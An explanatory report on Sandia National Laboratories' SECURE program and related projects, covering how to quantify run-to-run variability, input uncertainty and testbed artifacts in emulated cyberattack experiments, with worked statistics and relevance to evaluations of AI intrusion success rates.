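# Uncertainty quantification for cyber experiments: Sandia's SECURE program and what it offers tests of AI intrusion

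## What SECURE was and what it set out to measure

SECURE was a three-year research program at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that ended with a report in September 2021. It tried to make computer security experiments statistically rigorous. Its researchers built copies of computer networks out of virtual machines, launched attacks inside them, and studied how far the results could be trusted. A result might be how long a defender takes to notice an intruder, and the researchers wanted to know how much that time would vary if they repeated the experiment.

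The question now also matters to evaluators of AI systems, who have the systems try to break into similar virtual networks and report how often they succeed. Every source of error that the Sandia team looked for can distort these success rates.

*Science and Engineering of Cybersecurity by Uncertainty quantification and Rigorous Experimentation (SECURE)* (Pinar, Tarman and colleagues, 2021), the project's final report, starts from a complaint in the US government's 2016 plan for cybersecurity research. According to that plan, practitioners relied on heuristics and informal ideas of how attackers behave, often without mathematical or empirical validation. Experiments on live networks could in principle supply the evidence, but they are expensive, disrupt the people using the network and are sometimes not an option. *SECURE* (Pinar and Benz, 2019), an early presentation of the project, gives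 an example of the kind of number the project aimed to produce: the probability that a message from the President reaches military units within a given number of seconds.

### People, dates and money

Ali Pinar led the research, and Zach Benz was the first program manager. The final report lists nineteen authors. *SECURE LDRD Grand Challenge External Advisory Board Review #2* (Ammerlahn, 2019) describes a three-year project whose second year was fiscal 2020, so it started in or about October 2018, when the government's fiscal year 2019 began. That December, a team member gave an overview talk at Texas A&M University, which later became a partner in several experiments.

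SECURE was funded through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), the part of a national laboratory's budget that it may spend on research of its own choosing, under a mandate from Congress. Staff compete for the money through peer review. In SECURE's first year, LDRD paid for 404 projects at Sandia and came to $177.7 million, about 5.2% of the laboratory's costs, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *FY19 LDRD Annual Report* (2020). The median project size was $371,000. SECURE was a "Grand Challenge" project. Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed R&D* page describes these as its largest individual investments in discretionary research, with teams from across the laboratory working toward common milestones. *Foundations of Rigorous Cyber Experimentation* (Stickland, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports separately on a smaller companion project, which studied how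 uncertain network conditions affect the results of emulation.

A board of outside experts reviewed the work as it progressed. Early on, in March 2019, the board asked the team to define what would count as success, and doubted that the team knew enough about power systems to build realistic scenarios. A risk list from that October, included in Ammerlahn's review, raised the possibilities that validation would be too difficult and that the margins of uncertainty would be too wide to be practical. If the margins were too wide, the team planned to find the source and narrow it where possible, and otherwise to treat proof of wide margins as a useful result. That seems right, because a decision maker who learns that a detection time could be anywhere between ten seconds and five minutes has still learned something, even if it is unwelcome.

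### The model from nuclear weapons work

The United States halted explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Since then, its laboratories have judged the condition of the stockpile largely by computation. They run physics codes, check parts of the predictions against laboratory experiments, and estimate the uncertainty in the results. Pinar and his colleagues wanted to apply the approach of this program, called stockpile stewardship, to computer networks.

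The SECURE researchers were open about the difficulties. A physics code solves equations, but nobody has closed-form equations for a computer network. Physical quantities also tend to vary smoothly, so an engineer who has results at two temperatures can estimate what happens at a temperature in between. Many network settings have no intermediate values. A router is present or absent, and a port (a numbered entry point for network connections) is open or closed. In an early trial that Pinar and Benz describe, malware attacked eight devices on a model power grid, one at a time, and only the attacks on devices 4, 7 and 8 cut off any electricity. The result for device 4 could not have been estimated from the results for devices 3 and 5. Each additional machine on the network adds another dimension to the problem, and the adversary's behavior adds an uncertainty that Pinar and Benz call irreducible.

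An emulated network runs the actual software, bugs included, so the experimenter does not have to model the software's behavior with equations. But the weapons laboratories also had records from decades of real explosions, and nothing comparable exists for networks, which change with every software update.

The project had three strands. The first developed the emulations, work that Sandia calls "Emulytics", from "emulation" and "analytics". The second adapted statistical methods from engineering to this difficult kind of data. The third, adversarial optimization, used mathematical methods to search for the worst attack on a system and the best defense against it.

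### Kinds of model and the checks on them

A physical testbed runs real software on hardware like that of the system under study. An emulation keeps the real software but replaces most of the hardware. Each computer in the network becomes a virtual machine or a container (a lighter, isolated environment that shares its host's operating system), and a virtual network connects them. The real software runs at its normal pace, so ten minutes of network activity take ten minutes to emulate. A simulation also replaces the software, using an abstract representation that can run faster than real time. SECURE used the simulator ns-3, which models the movement of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. A mathematical model is more abstract still and consists of formulas for one or a few outputs, such as the expected number of alarms after ten seconds. Each of these four methods is less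 realistic than the one before it and, as a rule, takes fewer resources to run.

Each experiment estimates some output, called its quantity of interest, whatever kind of model it uses. Three activities, all with names taken from engineering, help determine whether to trust the estimate. Verification checks whether the model works as its builders intended. For an emulation, this includes checking that the host computer has enough processor time and memory for all its virtual machines, a problem physicists rarely face. Otherwise, the machines slow down and the experiment records behavior that the real network would never show, which is called an emulation artifact.

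Validation tests whether the model is accurate enough for its purpose. The project's handbook, *Science & Engineering of Cyber Security by Uncertainty Quantification and Rigorous Experimentation* (Pinar, Tarman and colleagues, 2021), describes it as a comparison with benchmark data, for which the experimenter needs a metric to decide what counts as close. An emulation can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, each virtual machine has all the resources it needs while the scenario leaves out a firewall that the real company has.

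In uncertainty quantification, the experimenter describes what is unknown about the inputs, usually as probability distributions, and works out how uncertain the outputs are as a result. A related method, sensitivity analysis, identifies which inputs affect the outputs most.

### Three sources of error

To distinguish the errors, suppose a team wants to know how long an intrusion detector takes to notice an attacker scanning a company's network. The team fixes every setting it controls, which gives one design point, and runs the emulation ten times, which gives ten replicates. The detection times average 40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 6 seconds.

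That scatter is run-to-run variability, which Pinar and colleagues attribute to factors such as the timing and order in which processes start and differences in the state of the host or the virtual machines. Running more replicates makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the scatter between individual runs. With ten replicates the standard error of the average is 6/√10, or 1.9 seconds; with a thousand it is 0.19 seconds.

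The team also does not know how busy the company's network is, so the traffic level is an uncertain input. Detection takes 30 seconds on average on a quiet network and 50 on a busy one, and every value in between is equally plausible. A thousand runs at one guessed traffic level do not show this uncertainty. Runs at many levels will map the 20-second range more accurately, but the range will not shrink until somebody measures the traffic at the company.

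Finally, suppose the virtual network delivers packets more slowly than the real one, so that every alarm comes 5 seconds late. This is model-form error, which is systematic rather than random. A million runs would give an answer 5 seconds too high with a tiny error bar, so only a comparison with better data can expose the mistake.

A little algebra shows what a budget of runs buys. Let the team draw N traffic levels at random from the plausible range, run r replicates at each, and average everything. The variance of that average is

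(V + s²/r) / N

where V is the variance between traffic levels and s² the variance between replicates. In the example V is about 33 and s² is 36. Forty traffic levels with ten replicates each give a standard error of 0.96 seconds. Four hundred levels with a single run each need the same 400 runs and give 0.42 seconds. So if the team only wants the overall average, it does better to spread its runs out. It needs some replicates all the same, because without them it cannot tell how much of the scatter comes from traffic and how much from chance. The 5-second error does not appear in the formula at all.

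### The attack on a grid operator

The studies share one scenario, an attack on a company that operates a power grid. It begins with an infection in the company's office network. The malware contacts a server on the internet from which the attackers control it, a step known as command and control. The attackers then move to an engineer's workstation in the control center and search for remote terminal units, the field devices through which the control center operates equipment in substations. They run CRASHOVERRIDE on the vulnerable units. Analysts associate this malware with the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid. The studies measure the damage as electrical load lost, in megawatts.

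The scenario grew under the board's questioning. The March 2019 version covered only the last step, with eight field devices whose locations the attacker already knew. By October the team had extended it to the full sequence and 24 devices. Both the control network and the grid, a synthetic model of Texas with 2,000 buses (connection points), are fictional. The team avoided real data to prevent problems with classification, according to Ammerlahn's slides. So none of the project's absolute figures describes an actual utility, but the methods, and perhaps some comparisons between conditions, might carry over.

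The experiments focused mostly on two steps. In the scanning study, an attacker at the engineer's workstation probes eight substations with 24 field devices between them. Four devices are vulnerable, meaning only that a particular port is open. Eight others answer the probes but are not vulnerable, and twelve do not respond. An intrusion detector watches the traffic and raises an alarm when suspicious packets arrive too densely. A fast scan finds the devices sooner, but a slow one is more likely to stay below the alarm threshold. The team recorded how many devices the attacker had found at each moment and when the first alarm came. The study measures whether an attacker finds the vulnerable devices, not whether an attempt to take one over would succeed.

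The command-and-control study uses the office network, which has ten workstations. Infected machines exchange messages with the outside server amid ordinary traffic, and a detector compares packets with known signatures of the malware. The detector can miss malicious packets or raise alarms over harmless ones, and when traffic exceeds its capacity, it lets packets through uninspected. The quantity of interest is the number of true and false alarms over time.

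Pinar and colleagues treated twelve inputs of this study as uncertain, including the number of infected workstations, which could range from zero to all ten. To simplify the experiment, they used a script to imitate the malware's messages instead of running live malware, and one virtual device to produce the traffic of many. They also left out the human analyst and assumed that administrators would notice an intrusion once enough alarms had accumulated. This assumption makes the statistics easier, but unread alarms are a familiar problem in real security teams, so the number of alarms is best treated as an upper limit on what a defender knows.

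### The workflow and the planned institute

Out of these studies the team distilled a recommended procedure in seven steps:

1. State the question precisely. "How many alarms will the detector raise in 60 seconds?" qualifies; "Will the detector work efficiently?" does not.
2. Define the approach: the inputs and outputs, the realism and scale required, and the kind of model that suits them.
3. Develop the model.
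4. Validate it against a more faithful representation or an independent model.
5. Define and run the experiment. This includes choosing the design points, typically at least ten for each input that varies, and the number of replicates at each.
6. Analyze the results, and return to the model if they differ wildly from the benchmark.
7. Document everything, raw data included, so that others can repeat the study.

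Most of this is standard practice in engineering. Pinar and colleagues acknowledge that validation is the weak spot, because no standard exists for benchmarking network emulations. They recommend validating single attack steps first, then groups of steps, then the full attack.

Sandia's own assessment of the project was generous. Its *Laboratory Directed Research and Development FY21 Annual Report* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2022) credits SECURE with an objective, validated process for quantifying a system's security, and with making it possible to calculate the return on security spending. *SECURE Overview* (Pinar, 2021), the project's closing presentation, makes similar claims but concedes that verification had been much harder than expected and that scaling up the methods remained a challenge. The pandemic and staff turnover had also slowed the work.

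The team planned to continue its work through a new institute, SCIRE. The institute was meant to keep the group together, bring in outside partners and link basic with applied research, starting with a workshop on 9 and 10 November 2021. Its full name was still unsettled. Pinar's August 2021 presentation calls it Sandia's Cyber security Innovation and Rigorous Experimentation Institute, while the final report a month later uses both "Institute on Rigorous Experimentation" and "Institute for". It is unclear whether SCIRE ever became a working institute. Sandia's 2022 annual report summarizes SECURE without mentioning a successor, and Sandia presents its work on emulated networks under the older name, Emulytics.

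## Repeated runs: how much identical experiments differ

Researchers who emulate networks have often run an experiment only once or a few times, a practice that Stickland and colleagues call the "hero" calculation. But an emulation can give different outputs from the same inputs, unlike much of computational physics, where the output is always the same and a single run is enough. *Uncertainty Quantification in Cyber Emulation*, an early SECURE talk by Swiler, Geraci and colleagues (2019), lists large variation between runs among the main obstacles to putting error bars on emulated experiments.

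### Why the same settings give different results

A network simulator such as ns-3 also uses random numbers, but the experimenter chooses the seed, the starting value from which they are generated. With the same seed, the simulator repeats a run exactly. An emulation has no single seed, because every virtual machine starts a complete operating system that collects its own randomness from hardware events. The host computer also decides from moment to moment which virtual machine gets the processor, so two programs that start a few milliseconds apart can reach the network in either order, and a packet may arrive just before or just after the intrusion detector has finished with the previous one. Pinar and colleagues mention small changes in the order of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, as one cause of the variation between runs.

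Some of the randomness comes from the scenario itself. The SECURE team set up its scanning study in two versions. In the "deterministic" version, the attacker probes the devices in a fixed order and the network delivers every packet. In the "stochastic" version, the order is random and the network drops 10% of packets. An attacker who tries the four vulnerable devices first will find them much sooner than one who reaches them last. Lost packets add to the variation between runs. If the losses are independent, the network drops at least one of the first four probes to the vulnerable devices in 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of runs.

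Only the scenario is deterministic, since the timing on the host still varies. The scatter in the first version therefore comes from the machines and their software, and any additional scatter in the second comes from the scan order and the lost packets.

### How many settings, how many replicates

The formula for the variance of an overall average, (V + s²/r)/N, follows from the law of total variance. Let X be the design point and Y the output of a run. Then

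Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term is the variance between design points, V, and the second is the average variance between replicates, s². Now take the mean of r independent replicates at one point. Averaging divides the second term by r but leaves the first alone, because all r runs share the same settings. The variance of this mean is therefore V + s²/r. Averaging over N independently drawn design points divides everything by N, so the standard error (SE) of the overall average is given by

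SE² = V/N + s²/(Nr)

Extra replicates reduce only the second term. In the example of the intrusion detector, where the traffic level was the uncertain input, V was 33.3 and s² was 36. Suppose the team tries ten traffic levels:

| Replicates at each level | Total runs | Standard error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 50 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.84 |

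The standard error stays above 1.83 seconds, the square root of V/10, however many replicates the team adds. Going from ten replicates to a hundred takes 900 more runs and lowers it by less than a tenth of a second. A hundred runs, each at a different traffic level, would give a standard error of 0.83 seconds. As a rough stopping rule, once r exceeds 10s²/V (here, at eleven replicates), further replicates can lower the standard error by less than 5%.

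More replicates per level are worthwhile if a new design point is expensive to prepare. If c is the cost of preparing a design point and k is the cost of a single run, the standard error for a fixed budget is smallest when r is about √(s²c/(Vk)). When preparation costs as much as nine runs, three replicates per level is best in the example.

All this applies to an overall average. To compare two settings, a team needs to run its replicates at those two. It needs about 23 runs at each of two traffic levels to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-second difference between them at the usual 5% significance level.

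Pinar and colleagues recommend replicates wherever the same settings can give different results, but don't say how many. They used ten at each of 40 design points in one part of the command-and-control study. Ten is more than enough under the stopping rule if s² is no larger than V.

Their rule of at least ten design points per uncertain input is harder to reconcile with the formula, which does not include the number of inputs. With one input, the rule requires ten design points. The table shows that even with ten replicates at each, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 seconds either side of the average, which is too wide for a team that needs to tell 38 seconds from 42. The rule makes sense for averages in one case, when d inputs act independently and each contributes the same variance v. V is then dv, so with 10d design points V/N is v/10 however many inputs there are. In practice,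 a few inputs usually contribute most of the variance.

The rule works better as a minimum for exploration, when the analyst wants to see which inputs matter, for instance by fitting polynomials to the results. To estimate an average, it is safer to run a small pilot, estimate V and s² from it, and use them to calculate N. To get a standard error of 1 second with two replicates per level, the team in the example would need 52 traffic levels, or 104 runs in total.

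Trying every combination of settings takes even more runs. Swiler and her colleagues describe a study of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, in which they varied four properties of a server. The properties had three, five, four and two possible values, giving 120 combinations. Ten replicates of each would take 1,200 runs.

### A thousand repeats of a scan

Each run in the scanning study produces a curve showing how many open ports the attacker has found over time. Erin Acquesta, Laura Swiler and Ali Pinar examined several datasets, with 1,000 replicates of port-scanning results, to see whether a few patterns could explain most of the differences between the curves.

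They compared two methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and XPCA. PCA treats each run as a list of numbers, one for each time step. It finds the pattern along which the runs differ most, then the next most important pattern, and so on. It can then approximate a run as the average curve plus some amount of each pattern. One pattern might, for example, distinguish scans that started quickly from those that started slowly. XPCA is a version of PCA for discrete data, such as a count of ports, which can only be a whole number.

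Pinar and colleagues report that PCA explained more of the variance, but XPCA reproduced the original curves with less error. They attribute the result to the discreteness of the data. Ordinary PCA can reconstruct a run as having found 2.6 ports, which is impossible. PCA may still be better for summarizing the scatter in a few numbers, but an analyst who wants to generate realistic artificial runs has reason to prefer XPCA.

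### FORCE: large networks and few runs

SECURE's networks were small enough to run a thousand times. Its companion project, FORCE, emulated networks of up to 10,000 machines and could run very few repeats. The team used Firewheel, a Sandia tool for building and controlling large virtual networks.

Stickland and his colleagues studied a published attack on I2P, a network that conceals who is communicating with whom. A machine on I2P publishes a record of how to contact it and shortly afterward checks that record anonymously. The attacker tries to match these two events by their timing, but makes a false match if another machine happens to look up the record first. The quantity of interest is the share of matches that are correct, which Christoph Egger and colleagues measured at 52% on the live network in 2013. Changes to I2P's software have since blocked the attack.

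The software the FORCE researchers inherited built a different network every time, even from the same parameters. Before they could study anything else, they had to rewrite it so that it always built the same network for a given size.

They then varied the number of machines, the bandwidth and processor cores of individual machines, the mix of bandwidths across the network, the amount of file sharing, and the number and length of the encrypted tunnels that carry I2P traffic. As the network grew from 150 machines to 10,000, the median match rate fell from 100% to 80%, and the spread of the middle half of the machines grew from 0.6 to 17.2 percentage points. Machines with more bandwidth had lower match rates. The number of processor cores had no visible effect, and the tunnel settings had no significant effect.

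The later runs, which included file sharing, allow some direct comparisons of the average match rate:

| Change in conditions | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| From 2,000 to 6,000 machines | 88.3% → 75.6% |
| From light to heavy file sharing, 2,000 machines | 88.3% → 81.0% |
| From light to heavy file sharing, 4,000 machines | 79.9% → 69.6% |
| From 20% to 80% of machines sharing files, light sharing, 2,000 machines | 88.3% → 87.3% |

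Three runs with 2,000 machines had the same settings, except possibly for the tunnels, so they indicate how much results vary by chance. Their match rates were 87.3%, 89.4% and 89.8%, a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Three runs give only a crude estimate, but the effects of network size and heavy file sharing are clearly larger than this. Having more machines share files had an effect of only one point, which could be due to chance.

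The attacker probably makes more false matches on a large or busy network because other machines there look up records more often. Across the experiments, the average number of lookups per machine had a correlation of −0.86 with the match rate.

Averaging over the hundreds or thousands of machines in each run accounts for only part of the randomness, though Stickland and colleagues argue that it is enough. Machines in the same run share one network and one history, so they are not independent replicates. If individual match rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, treating 2,000 machines as independent would give a standard error of 0.2 points, far below the 1.3-point scatter among the three similar runs.

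Results from small groups of machines are even less reliable. Egger's team had used six target machines, so the FORCE researchers repeatedly drew groups of six identically configured machines from an emulated network of 3,000. Among faster machines, the median match rates of these groups could differ by more than 10 percentage points. The 52% measured on the live network was therefore also quite uncertain.

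The live network had between 18,000 and 28,000 active machines, more than Stickland and colleagues could emulate, so they fitted a regression to 19 of their runs and extrapolated it to 21,000 machines. It predicted a match rate of 52.2%, with a prediction interval from 33% to 71.5%. The live measurement is consistent with this prediction, as they say, but a live result of 40% or 65% would have been too. The prediction is also for a network twice as large as any they ran.

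Time was the main limit on the number of runs. An experiment often took a week or two, including four or five days of running. Testing every combination of the seven inputs would have required 4,374 runs. A smaller design, which tests three values of each input in selected combinations, would still have needed 57 runs, or one to two years of work at that pace. Early in the project, the team repeated an experiment two more times to check that the results were stable. After that, it mostly changed one or two inputs at a time by hand, which Stickland and colleagues acknowledge was not ideal. Smaller networks would not have solved the problem, because I2P behaves differently on them. With 500 machines, the match rate was 98%, and the researchers left that run out of the regression as unrealistic.

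### Noise studies in a later Sandia project

*DRE* (Thorpe, Coffey and colleagues, September 2025) describes Designing for Resilience through Emulation, a three-year project that set out to make such statistical studies routine at Sandia. The project's first demonstration is a good argument for running replicates.

The team emulated a refueling station at a port and released a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, to disrupt the station's power supply. They varied how often infected machines contacted the attacker's server and how much extra time passed between the steps of the attack. They scored the system's resilience from 0 to 1 and expected the score to change steadily with both settings, but found almost no relationship.

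The researchers had assumed the model was deterministic, so they had not first measured how much its results varied at fixed settings. Follow-up work traced most of the variation to the period before the worm reached its target. The worm spread in an unpredictable order and could reinfect the same machines until they ran short of memory. This affected the timing of the attack far more than the two settings did. In the formula, s² was so much larger than V that the scatter hid the effect of the inputs.

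Thorpe and colleagues now recommend starting every analysis with a noise study, which repeats the experiment many times with all inputs fixed. They advise beginning with the simplest version of the model and adding one layer of complexity at a time, so that any new variation can be traced to the latest addition. The study is also worth repeating at several design points, since the scatter may differ between them. If a bug causes the variation, it needs fixing, but randomness that a real attack would also have should stay in the model and be measured.

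The second demonstration followed this advice. It used a model of a small power grid that loses a generator and some transmission lines. To prevent a wider blackout, the control system has to send a command to disconnect some customers. Some runs included a denial-of-service attack intended to block the command. The noise study covered ten conditions with 16 replicates each, for 160 runs in all. One condition had no disruption, one had only the physical damage, one had only the cyberattack, and seven combined the two with different attack timings.

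With identical settings, the attack stopped the command in some runs but not in others. After consulting the people who built the model, the team kept this variability as part of the scenario. Sixteen replicates are enough to discover such behavior but not to measure it well. If an attack succeeded in eight of 16 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 28% to 72%.

The team then planned a much larger study, with 40 replicates at each of 36 design points, or 1,440 runs. It had trouble processing and moving so much data, and the first analysis used only three replicates per point. The resilience score took only the values zero, one third, two thirds and one, which are the possible averages of three yes-or-no results. For an outcome with a true probability of 50%, three replicates give a standard error of 29 percentage points, while 40 would give 8. Thorpe and colleagues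 fitted fast approximate models to the scores, with poor results. They blame sharp jumps in the data and the attack's inconsistent success. Having so few replicates can't have helped, since it makes a gradual change in probability hard to distinguish from a jump.

Replicates also helped the researchers catch errors. Their plots showed isolated spikes, and with only one run per design point, they could not tell whether a spike was a real feature of the system or the result of a failed run. Smaller "spot checks", with five to ten runs at a few chosen points, also exposed several bugs before the main experiments began.

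### Errors that every run shares

Replicates cannot reveal an error that shifts every result equally, such as the alarms that came 5 seconds late in the earlier example. If the shift is b, the mean squared error of the overall average is

b² + V/N + s²/(Nr)

Such errors can come from the measuring tools. Packetbeat, the program that originally recorded network traffic in the resilience project, discarded any packet it could not interpret. It had no built-in support for detecting the attacker's control messages, so the team had to collect them with a separate tool. If the team had relied on Packetbeat alone, those messages would have been missing from the data no matter how many times they repeated the experiment.

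The analysis can also introduce an error shared by every run. When the FORCE researchers shortened the time window for counting a match by two seconds, the average match rate rose slightly in every group of machines. They could not have learned which window was right by doing more runs. An overloaded host may also cause a shared error by delaying every replicate in much the same way.

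## Deliberate overload: finding errors made by the testbed

An overloaded host can delay every replicate alike, so to find the error an experimenter has to change the load and see whether the results change with it. Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Cyber Emulation Experiments Through Virtual Machine and Host Metrics*, did this for SECURE's scanning and command-and-control scenarios, increasing the load on one host until the results shifted. They also looked for host metrics that could reveal the same problem in later experiments, when nobody knows in advance whether the host is overloaded.

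The study covers only one part of verification, namely whether the host has enough resources. An emulation with plenty of processor time could still carry unrealistic traffic.

### Heller's network invariants

The work builds on an idea from Brandon Heller's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Reproducible Network Research with High-Fidelity Emulation*. Heller proposed checking emulations against "network invariants", timing properties that should hold for any experiment, network layout or emulation software. For example, a link that carries 10 million bits per second takes 1.2 milliseconds to send a 12,000-bit packet. If a virtual link sends a queue of such packets faster or slower than that, the emulator has made a timing error. The experimenter can detect this error without knowing what result the experiment should produce.

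Heller worked with Mininet, an emulator that runs lightweight virtual hosts on a single Linux machine. *Reproducible Network Experiments Using Container-Based Emulation* (2012) tested a version of Mininet by reproducing the main results of published network experiments. An experimenter can also label a whole run inaccurate if too many packets took the wrong time to cross a link. This is harder when the emulation spans several computers, because their clocks disagree. *Passive Delay Measurement for Fidelity Monitoring of Distributed Network Emulation* (Elbouanani, Barakat and colleagues, 2021) presented a way to measure such delays to within a few microseconds.

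The Sandia team used full virtual machines and took a wider set of readings, such as processor demand, from them and from the host. It called these readings telemetry. A work-in-progress version of the paper, *WiP* (Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues, 2022), argues that telemetry will suit large scenarios better when something other than bandwidth is the bottleneck. But the team had to find by experiment how much processor load is too much, because no setting determines that limit in the way a link's settings determine how long a packet should take.

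### Adding copies until the host ran short

Each copy of the scenario had its own virtual machines and its own isolated virtual network, so copies could affect one another only through the host they shared. Within a copy, runs followed one after another. The team kept the planned number of runs at each setting close to 400 and changed how many took place at the same time:

| Copies in parallel | Planned runs per copy | Virtual machines on the host |
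|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 27 |
| 2 | 200 | 54 |
| 4 | 100 | 108 |
| 5 | 80 | 135 |
| 10 | 40 | 270 |
| 20 | 20 | 540 |
| 33 | 12 | 891 |
| 50 | 8 | 1,350 |

This makes 3,196 planned runs, of which 3,038 produced enough usable data. The command-and-control study had 200 planned runs at each of six settings (1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies), and 1,187 of the 1,200 were usable. Its copies were much smaller, with four virtual machines each.

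In the scanning scenario, the researchers measured the time to the first alarm, using the deterministic version to make the effect of the load easier to see. In the command-and-control scenario, they counted the alarms raised after 1, 5, 10 and 16 seconds. About four packets per second carried the malware's signature, three of them malicious and one harmless, so a detector that keeps up should raise about 40 alarms in ten seconds.

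Collecting telemetry also uses the host's resources. Earlier research by Quan Jia and colleagues found that taking readings every tenth of a second or more often disturbed hosts with hundreds of virtual machines. The Sandia team took readings every one to ten seconds and saw no sign in its tests that this affected the results.

### Comparing crowded runs with the baseline

Thorpe and colleagues treated the results from a single copy as the truth and compared the other settings with them in two ways.

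Tukey's test compares the averages of several groups. Eight settings form 28 pairs, and if an analyst tested each pair separately at the 5% level, there would be roughly an even chance of finding a difference where none exists. Tukey's test prevents this by demanding a larger gap. With n runs in each group, two averages differ significantly if the gap between them exceeds

q × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation within groups and q is a constant that grows with the number of groups. For eight large groups q is about 4.3, so with 400 runs in each the test detects a shift of 0.21 standard deviations. If detection times have a standard deviation of 6 seconds, that is 1.3 seconds.

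The test assumes that results within each group follow a normal distribution, that all groups have the same variance and that runs are independent. Overload puts all three assumptions in doubt. Crowded runs varied more than uncrowded ones, and 50 copies running at once are all affected by the same conditions on the host. The 400 runs at that setting were done in about eight batches, so they may provide much less information than 400 independent runs.

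The second measure, the ratio of acceptability, is the share of runs whose result falls within the middle 95% of the baseline. It can detect changes that don't affect the average. If results are normally distributed and overload doubles their standard deviation without changing the average, the ratio falls from 95% to 67%. A test of averages can't detect this change. Tukey's test is better at detecting small shifts in the average. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation lowers the ratio only to 94%, but Tukey's test will often detect it with 400 runs per group.

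The team then evaluated its warning indicators, each of which combined a telemetry reading with a limit. It labeled a run valid if the result fell within the middle 95% of the baseline, and compared these labels with each indicator's classifications in a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix. An indicator can err by discarding a valid run or keeping an invalid one. Even a perfect host would produce some "invalid" runs, because 5% of the baseline lies outside that range.

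### Later alarms on a crowded host

With up to ten copies, the average detection time did not differ significantly from the baseline. With 20, 33 and 50 copies, detection took longer on average and the times varied more, with a long tail of late alarms. This is probably because the detector reacts to the density of suspicious packets, and virtual machines short of resources sent their probes more slowly. The attacker therefore appears to stay hidden longer on an overloaded host than it would on a real network.

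Ten copies running in parallel complete 400 runs in roughly the time one copy needs for 40, with no detectable change in the average. A team that has done this check once can therefore get many more replicates from the same machine.

The researchers tested several indicators and settled on different limits for the two scenarios:

| Reading | Meaning | Limit for scanning | Limit for command and control |
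|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cycles | Time a virtual machine waits for the host's processor | 0 | 1 |
| System load | Number of processes that demand processor time on the host | 64 | 14 |
| Throughput | Network traffic per second, averaged over the run | At least 250 kilobytes | Too little data |
| Interrupts | Interruptions of the system per second | Not used | 2,250 |

In the scanning study, filtering runs by system load or throughput left a set that matched the baseline better than filtering by stolen cycles did. The load limit let through more bad runs than the throughput limit, which discarded more good ones. Filtering by each of the three indicators discarded many runs with acceptable detection times, especially when many copies ran together.

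Some of this waste comes from how the team set the throughput limit. The limit of 250 kilobytes per second was the average for the single-copy runs. If throughput varies evenly around its average, about half of the runs on an uncrowded host fall below the limit. System load is averaged over a minute, but a scanning run lasts only seconds, so the reading partly reflects earlier runs. It also describes the whole host, so it does not show whether a particular copy got its share of processor time.

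Better agreement after filtering is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Tukey's test finds fewer differences when it has fewer runs. Thorpe and colleagues mention this weakness in the earlier version of their paper. If a filter leaves only 20 of the 400 runs at a crowded setting, the smallest statistically significant shift rises from 0.21 to about 0.7 standard deviations. Even a filter that discarded runs at random would improve the agreement. The ratio of acceptability does not have this flaw, because random deletion leaves it unchanged on average.

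### Why the second scenario needed a weaker host

The command-and-control scenario at first showed no overload. The results were similar however many copies ran, and none of the comparisons was significant. The scenario put too little load on the testbed. It had four virtual machines instead of 27, and one machine generated all the malicious traffic, whereas the scanner had to maintain connections to many devices. The team could not solve this by adding copies, because a problem in its software prevented it from running 50 or more.

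Instead, the researchers halved the host's processing power, from 64 logical cores to 32. The number of alarms now differed from the baseline at 20 and 40 copies. They combined the results from the four time points by averaging the p-values of the Tukey tests, but averaging can hide a real difference. If one time point has a p-value of 0.01 and the others have 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.45, which suggests no difference.

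The load limit also had to change. In the scanning study, the researchers had set it at 64, one process for each core. On the weaker host, which had 32 cores, a limit of 14 removed the unreliable runs more effectively than the equivalent limit of 32. Averaging the load over a minute may partly explain this. If 60 processes compete for 32 cores for ten seconds and only four are active for the rest of the minute, the average load is about 13, even though the host was badly overloaded for those ten seconds.

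The team chose the limit of 14 after seeing that load rose gradually with the number of copies and then sharply at 20 and 40. It judged the limit on the same runs, which tends to make an indicator look better than it is. A fairer test would apply the limit to new runs. Interrupts looked less promising, because their typical values barely changed with the number of copies and every setting had many outliers. Thorpe and colleagues found no indicator that clearly worked for both scenarios. Other teams could reuse the procedure, but they would have to repeat it for each new scenario and host.

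The host itself matters more than its specifications suggest. Results differed markedly between machines in Sandia's cluster that should have performed alike, and the paper notes that Aleksander Maricq and colleagues had reported similar variability in 2018. This adds a term to the standard error. If W is the variance between hosts and a team divides its runs evenly among H randomly chosen hosts, then

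SE² = V/N + s²/(Nr) + W/H

If hosts differ with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, a thousand runs on one host still leave a standard error of at least 3 seconds in an estimate meant to apply to all such hosts. Dividing the runs among four hosts reduces the error from host differences to 1.5 seconds. If each of two conditions runs on a different host, the difference between the hosts will look like an effect of the condition.

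### Whether one copy is free of artifacts

Everything so far depends on the single-copy results being right. In the earlier version of their paper, Thorpe and colleagues compare this assumption to a mathematical axiom, because they need it to prove the rest but it would be hard to prove. Even a single copy of a large enough scenario could overwhelm a host.

The scanning study's results give the assumption some support. One copy put 27 virtual machines on a host with 64 logical cores, and the average detection time did not change significantly with up to ten copies. If 27 machines had already strained the host, 270 should have strained it far more.

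This reasoning works only for errors that grow with the load. *On the Fidelity of Network Experiments Using Single Machine Emulation* (2015), a paper from Bell Labs, warns that Linux's networking software can produce erroneous results unless researchers configure it properly. A configuration error may affect the results as much when running one copy as when running fifty, in which case adding copies will not reveal it.

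Some errors may even be larger on a quiet host, because its processors enter power-saving modes more often. A processor in such a mode has to wake up when a packet arrives, which delays the packet, so Elbouanani and colleagues switched these modes off. The delay is probably negligible for a detection time measured in seconds, but it could matter in an experiment on network latency.

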